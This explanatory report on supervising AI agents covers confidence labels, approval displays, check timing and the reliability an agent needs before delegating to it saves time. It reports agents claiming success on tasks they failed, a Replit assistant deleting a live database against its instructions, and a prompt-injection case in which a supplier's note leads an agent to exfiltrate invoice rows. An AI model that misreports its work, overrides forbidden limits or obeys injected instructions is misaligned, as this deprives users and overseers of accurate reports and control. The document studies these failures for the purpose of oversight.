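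That should suit someone who supervises several agents, if the labels are informative. For most models that Rabanser and colleagues tested on airline tasks, stated confidence identified failures no better than chance. Suppose such an agent fails at 30 of 100 tasks and labels 20 of its reports "unsure" roughly at random. About 6 of the failures would be labelled "unsure" and the other 24 "sure". The 80 "sure" reports would be right about 70 percent of the time, the same as with no labels, but a user who trusted the labels would check only the 20 "unsure" ones. An automatic detector of false claims, like those described earlier, might supply better labels than the agent.

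A display can also imply certainty that nobody has measured. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant thought the flowchart and the linked text suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". Neither showed what the agent had failed to find, but the checklist did. In the third study, another participant complained that a check mark looked completely confident and left no way to express doubt.

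### Putting evidence beside the report

Showing evidence beside a report makes the report quicker to check and may also help people catch more errors, but faster checking does not guarantee better detection. The combined display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested led people to accept more answers without detecting more errors, and made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. This was probably because the display followed the agent's own account, so the same mistake appeared in both the answer and the evidence for it.

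Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, took their evidence from a separate recorder of what the agent did. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look harmless, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

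The study had 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four displays. Each person approved or refused 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The last column is calculated from the pooled counts, with unsafe requests as the signal and refusals as detections.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 1.26 |
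| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of all earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the action's combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 1.77 |

The rise in sensitivity shows that people became better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, rather than just refusing more often. Most of the improvement came from the facts themselves. Arranging them around the effect of the action reduced unsafe approvals by about 8 more points, but the uncertainty interval runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

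The results could also be better because the question was simpler. Comparing an action with a stated rule takes less work than deciding whether a researched answer is correct. The statements in this experiment were also always accurate. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to generate them, it raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations. They warn that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers, and say the next study should test this.

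For a coding agent, equivalent evidence would be a list of the files it opened and changed, or test output that the harness recorded, shown next to the relevant claim. The program that Smyth and colleagues used to find unread files could put "180 of 240 files opened" beside a claim of a complete review. A user could read that in seconds, although it would not show that the agent had understood the files.

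### Asking for approval during the task

If users check only at the end, an early error may have spoiled everything after it, and better evidence cannot remove that risk. *When Should Users Check?* models when to check during a task. When a check shows that something is wrong, the user searches the steps since the last check for the first mistake and corrects it, and the agent repeats the work from there. The model gives each step a probability of success and works backwards from the end of the task to choose the checks that minimise expected total time.

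A simpler calculation shows how the value of a check depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose a task has ten steps of one minute each, and a check takes one minute. If there is an error in the first five steps, a check after the fifth saves the five minutes the agent would otherwise spend on later steps that have to be redone. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of an early error is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), so the check saves about two minutes on average. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the check saves only about 15 seconds and is not worth making, so agents should ask less often as they improve.

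In the experiment, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. The average task took 265 seconds with a single check at the end and 229 seconds with checks at the times the model chose, a reduction of 13.5 percent. The reduction was about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks.

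The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of every seven trials contained an error, but the success rates the researchers assumed imply errors in only about two thirds of tasks. Participants also spent about 78 percent of the measured time waiting for the agent. A person who does something else while waiting loses less when the agent repeats a step, but more from each interruption. In their model, the researchers also assumed that a check always reveals whether the work is correct, but participants in their preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

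People's sense of when to check was unreliable. Many considered shopping trivial and wanted few interruptions, but the shopping agent had the highest error rate per step (12.5 percent).

To a user, an approval request is like an alarm, and a request to approve a harmless action is like a false alarm. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. If only 1 in 100 were, and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then with the fullest display they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe actions in 1,000 requests, compared with 4 or 5 with the short description. They would also refuse 140 legitimate requests instead of about 80, and spend about nine hours reading instead of four and a half.

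They probably would not keep behaving that way. Hossain and colleagues cite field research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and they expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. This is a form of the cry-wolf effect, except that people who stop paying attention to approval requests usually click "approve", which lets the action go ahead.

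Letting software settle the clear cases is one way to ask less of people. When Hossain and colleagues' monitor could block actions by itself, one agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. But when the monitor received only part of the record, blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77 percent. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing, but they have not tested this.

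### How readily should an agent admit doubt?

A developer can also train or instruct an agent to express doubt more readily. This works like lowering an alarm's threshold. Wickens and Colcombe explain that a lower threshold should lead people to rely more on the alarm's silence and comply less with its alerts.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks and has a modest ability to detect its own failures (a *d′* of 1). As in earlier examples, accepting a failed task wastes 100 minutes, and an 8-minute check always reveals a failure. The user checks every task the agent warns about and accepts the rest.

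| How readily the agent warns | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | "Done" reports that are right | Warnings that are right | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 1.5 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 91% | 45% | 880 |
| Sometimes | 5 of 10 | 14 of 90 | 94% | 26% | 650 |
| Often | 8 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 96% | 18% | 580 |

The agent that warns most often wastes the least time, although more than four in five of its warnings are needless. A high share of false alarms is therefore a reason for fewer warnings only when users stop responding. In this example, if users check fewer than about 82 percent of the frequent warnings, they would do better with the agent that warns sometimes, provided they heed all of its warnings.

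Whether people respond to warnings depends on their workload and on how hard it is to check them, as the chemical-plant experiments showed. Someone who supervises one agent and can check its work quickly may therefore benefit from more warnings than someone who supervises ten. An agent that stops to ask a question and waits for the answer also causes more delay than one that notes its doubt in the final report.

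The developer gains more by improving the agent's ability to recognise failure. With a *d′* of 2 instead of 1, the agent that warns sometimes would flag about 8 of its 10 failures without giving more false warnings, and the loss would fall from 650 to 340 minutes.

### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The list below ranks remedies by how well the evidence supports them for someone who uses an agent, so experiments with agents count for more than experiments with alarms. It leaves out automatic detectors and blocking because their tests measured what the software caught, not how people used it.

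| Remedy | Why it ranks here | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show facts from an independent record | Large fall in unsafe approvals, in a direct test with agents' actions | One exploratory study in which half the requests were unsafe |
| 2. Grade outputs by certainty | Gains in more than one alarm experiment, mostly for busy people | Agents' own confidence is often uninformative |
| 3. Ask for checks during the task | A controlled experiment found a clear saving of time | Simulated agents, with errors in nearly every trial |
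| 4. Disclose predictive values | Better than other figures for the same aid | No clear gain in score over learning from feedback |
| 5. Make the agent admit doubt more readily | Follows from signal detection theory and alarm research | No direct test of how users respond |
| 6. Summarise the agent's own account | People caught no more errors and were surer of wrong answers | Only 12 participants |

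## Is there a minimum reliability above which an agent helps?

For any task, there is a success rate above which handing it to an agent saves time. That rate can be below 15 percent or above 95 percent, so the 70 percent figure for alarms is a poor guide to it. The rate depends on how long the task takes by hand, how long it takes to instruct the agent and check its work, and how much harm an unnoticed failure does.

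### When delegating saves time

Suppose a person can do a task by hand in *T* minutes, and needs *s* minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails and the person notices, the person does the task by hand after all, which takes another *T* minutes. A fraction *m* of failures goes unnoticed, and each of these eventually wastes *D* minutes, for example because somebody has to trace a fault months later. The average time with the agent is

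*s* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*T* + *mD*].

Delegating saves time when this is less than *T*, so *p* has to be greater than

1 − (*T* − *s*) / [(1 − *m*)*T* + *mD*].

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task takes 60 minutes by hand, and that instructing the agent and checking its work take 15. If the person notices every failure, the threshold is *s*/*T*, or 25 percent. The agent can fail three times out of four without wasting time overall, because each attempt risks 15 minutes for a chance to save 60. If 30 percent of failures go unnoticed and each of those adds 300 minutes of work, the average failure adds 132 minutes (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 300), and the threshold rises to 66 percent.

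| Failures that go unnoticed | Average loss per failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 25% |
| 10% | 84 minutes | 46% |
| 30% | 132 minutes | 66% |
| 50% | 180 minutes | 75% |
| All | 300 minutes | 85% |

An agent with a 50% success rate would save time in the first two rows and waste it in the others, so success rate alone does not determine whether an agent helps.

The share of failures that go unnoticed depends on both the agent and its user. In Advani's customer-service runs, agents claimed success in 36 percent of their failures. In the best-controlled review study, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers, or 46 percent. If people notice every failure the agent admits and miss 46 percent of those it claims as successes, about 17 percent of failures go unnoticed and the threshold is 55 percent. If the agent claimed success after every failure, the threshold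 would be 74 percent. The 36 and 46 percent figures come from different agents and tasks, so this calculation only illustrates how much it could matter whether an agent admits its failures.

The threshold also depends on who is delegating. An expert who could do the task in 20 minutes needs an agent that succeeds 75 percent of the time if every failure is noticed, and 95 percent of the time if 30 percent of failures go unnoticed. For someone who would need four hours, the thresholds are 6 and 13 percent. These comparisons hold the other quantities constant, although an expert would probably also instruct and check the agent faster.

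People can also rerun the agent after a failure instead of doing the task themselves. If attempts are independent, this does not change the threshold, because a second attempt is worthwhile under the same conditions as the first, but it saves more time above the threshold. If the person notices every failure and the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, rerunning it until it succeeds takes 30 minutes on average, compared with 45 if the person takes over after the first failure.

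#### How much to check

A user can lower the reliability threshold by spending more time checking, because fewer failures then go unnoticed. Suppose instructing the agent takes 5 minutes. The user could then accept everything unchecked and miss every failure, spend 10 minutes on a check that misses 30 percent of failures, or spend 20 minutes on a check that misses none.

| Agent's success rate | No check | 10-minute check | 20-minute check |
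|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 155 minutes | 81 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 70% | 95 minutes | 55 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 90% | 35 minutes | 28 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 98% | 11 minutes | 18 minutes | 26 minutes |
| **Success rate needed** | **82%** | **66%** | **42%** |

The agent that succeeds half the time is useful only with the most thorough check. The one that succeeds 98 percent of the time saves the most time when nobody checks it, provided an unnoticed failure wastes no more than 300 minutes. A user who copies the checking habits of someone with a better agent, or with less at stake, could therefore make a useful agent harmful.

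#### Tasks nobody would have done by hand

The formula counts the full 60 minutes as a benefit, but people also give agents tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it isn't very important to the project. METR therefore distinguishes gains in speed from gains in the value of the work.

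Suppose a task would take 60 minutes by hand but is worth only 20 minutes of the person's time, so the person drops it if the agent visibly fails. If instructing and checking the agent takes 15 minutes and every failure is visible, the agent has to succeed 75 percent of the time to break even, compared with 25 percent for a task the person would otherwise do by hand. If 30 percent of failures go unnoticed and each of those wastes 300 minutes, the thresholds rise to 95 and 66 percent. An agent can therefore appear to save a great deal of time on low-value tasks while leaving its user worse off.

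### Why 70 percent does not transfer

The studies behind the 70 percent figure met conditions that agents mostly do not, and the differences push the threshold in opposite directions.

The people in those studies could see all the raw data the aid used. An agent's user could in principle open the same files and web pages the agent did, but reading them all would be much of the work the user wanted to avoid. Some of the evidence may also be gone, for example if a website has changed since the agent visited it. Users will therefore miss more of the agent's failures, which raises the minimum reliability at which the agent helps.

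**A known error rate.** Participants expected their aid to make mistakes. Most users expect the same of agents, but they seldom know how often an agent fails on their kind of task. Not knowing this doesn't change the threshold, but it makes it harder for users to tell whether their agent is above it.

In a typical alarm experiment, a person without the aid took seconds to judge whether a signal was present, whereas a person without an agent has to do the whole task. An agent can therefore save far more time, so the reliability threshold can be much lower than 70 percent. If the person could not do the task at all, there is no unaided baseline to compare with.

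Researchers can count an alarm's errors because each output is either right or wrong. An agent's work can be partly right, so a threshold of 66 percent means little until its users agree on what counts as a success. Rein and colleagues had a similar problem with the FAA's conflict detector, which passed or failed depending on which cases they counted.

These conditions also do not account for the changes that agents make themselves. A person can ignore a false alarm with little loss, but cannot ignore a change that an agent has already made. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. Such a failure can do far more harm than the time lost by doing the task by hand.

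### What trials of net benefit have found

In most experiments, people do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

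People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance relative to the AI (*g* = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the combination did better than either one alone (*g* = 0.46 relative to the person).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why no single level of accuracy could serve as the threshold. Participants did different tasks with equally accurate AI systems.

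| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The bird classifier was less accurate than its users but still raised their accuracy by 9 points. This is possible when people and the classifier make different mistakes and people can tell which judgement to trust. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI. The older generalisation that an aid helps when it is more accurate than its user does not account for this result.

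These experiments are weaker evidence about agents than their number suggests. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22) but not statistically significant. In creative tasks, which are closer to an agent's work, a person and an AI together slightly outperformed the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but this difference was not statistically significant either.

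The pattern may also change as systems improve. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), when the same meta-analysis was restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, it found no overall difference between people working with AI and the better of the person or the AI alone. But an update covering only generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), again found a loss. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but among the 171 effect sizes that included the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35).

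AI agents carried out this updated review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check, not a formal test of accuracy. A second agent from a different model family largely agreed with the first, but both could have made the same mistakes. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust an agent's output after a light check. The review's agreement with the earlier analysis done by people is some reassurance.

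#### Trials with software developers

Software development offers more direct evidence about whole tasks. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers believed AI had sped them up, and on average they overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

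The delegation formula offers one way to interpret the slowdown. If developers had handed over every task and noticed every failure, a 19 percent slowdown would mean that *s*/*T* equaled *p* + 0.19. With an agent that succeeded half the time, instructing and checking would then have taken 69 percent as long as doing the task by hand. This is a rough reading, since developers could use the tools for only part of a task, but it shows how a tool that often succeeds can slow down people who already know the code well.

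In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

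Both newer estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than estimated. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20 by hand. Others declined to take part. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks and people that AI may help most, and METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any gain.

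Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the overestimation. In METR's survey, run between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and their speed by 3 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more measures of value. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

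These studies do not identify how reliable an agent must be before it helps. METR varied whether developers could use AI, not how reliable it was, and the main analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues sorted experiments by whether the person or the AI did better alone. To find a threshold, researchers would have to give comparable people agents with different success rates on the same tasks, then measure both the time saved and the time lost to unnoticed failures.

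### Helping a person and working unattended

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more independently it works. If a person reviews its output before it takes effect, an inconsistent suggestion is only an annoyance, but the failures of an unattended customer-service agent reach customers directly. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

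The delegation formula gives the same result when failures are serious. Suppose an unnoticed failure wastes 3,000 minutes and the other numbers stay the same. The unattended agent needs only the 5 minutes of instruction.

| How people use the agent | Failures that go unnoticed | Average time at 90% success | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer checks the work | 5% | 36 minutes | 78% |
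| A less careful reviewer checks it | 30% | 109 minutes | 95% |
| Nobody checks it | All | 305 minutes | 98% |

Doing the task by hand takes 60 minutes, so the 90 percent agent saves time only with the careful reviewer. The argument assumes that review catches most failures, but studies of people judging agents' work give reason to doubt this. A user who is formally in charge of an agent can still approve nearly everything it does, so it would be risky to set a lower reliability threshold merely because a person is in charge.

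#### More automation, better routine work, worse recovery

Older research suggests that review also becomes harder as a system takes over more of the job. A 2014 meta-analysis in *Human Factors* pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. It divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more within one stage or covers later stages.

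For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the outcome rises with more automation.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | −0.34 |
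| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what is happening | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work but left people less able to take over when it failed. This trade-off seemed strongest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the amount of automation had a correlation of 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown.

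The −0.90 is uncertain. The values for individual studies imply that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The method is also coarse, because it ranks conditions by whether they differed significantly and ignores the size of the difference.

An agent that does a whole task is far beyond this boundary, since it gathers the information, chooses what to do and does it. Its user may know little about the work when it fails, so taking over could take longer than doing the task from the start. The user also has less reason to look closely as failures become rare. If an agent fails at 10 of 100 tasks and its user catches 7 of those failures, 3 go unnoticed, as many as if the agent had failed at only 3 and the user had never checked.

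The comparison is limited because people in the older experiments had to take over a running process, such as a flight or a chemical plant, whereas someone whose coding agent has failed can usually stop and read. The main danger for that person is probably failing to notice the failure rather than failing to recover from it. The researchers recommend that people who may have to take over from a failed system keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. This advice may still apply to an agent's user, who could, for example, choose between proposed plans before the agent begins.

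### Should there be a numerical bar?

A fixed minimum would help organisations decide whether to release an agent before they have much experience of it. Users' impressions can be a poor guide, since developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether a tool saved them time. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a protected trial to real use, as aircraft systems must meet certification requirements before entering service. A published minimum would also give regulators something to audit.

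Safety engineers usually set reliability thresholds for dangerous failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the FAA's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target allows many harmless errors, each of which would count as much as a catastrophic one in an overall success rate.

In the calculations above, the threshold ranges from 6 to 98 percent for reasons unrelated to the agent's quality, which is an argument against setting a single minimum. A single success rate also doesn't show whether an agent's failures are predictable enough for its user to avoid them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for a reliability score without fixing the underlying failures, and that a company could release an agent too early based only on a good score.

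A bar on unnoticed failures would avoid some of these problems. In the example with a loss of 3,000 minutes and 15 minutes of instructing and checking, the agent saves time under these conditions:

| Agent's success rate | Largest share of failures that can go unnoticed | Unnoticed failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 13% | 1.3 |
| 97% | 49% | 1.5 |

The limit on unnoticed failures is nearly the same for all three agents, although they fail at 20, 10 and 3 tasks in 100. When unnoticed failures do far more harm than noticed ones, the limit is a little below (*T* − *s*)/*D*, here 1.5 per 100 tasks. A team could therefore set the limit from what the work is worth and what a hidden failure would waste, without agreeing on how capable the agent has to be. The limit applies to the agent and its reviewers together, so a team could meet it with a better agent, a more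 honest one or more careful checking.

Such a threshold is hard to test because somebody has to find the failures that ordinary checking missed. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1.3 in 100 tasks end in an unnoticed failure, a team would have to thoroughly re-examine 229 independent tasks and find no such failures.
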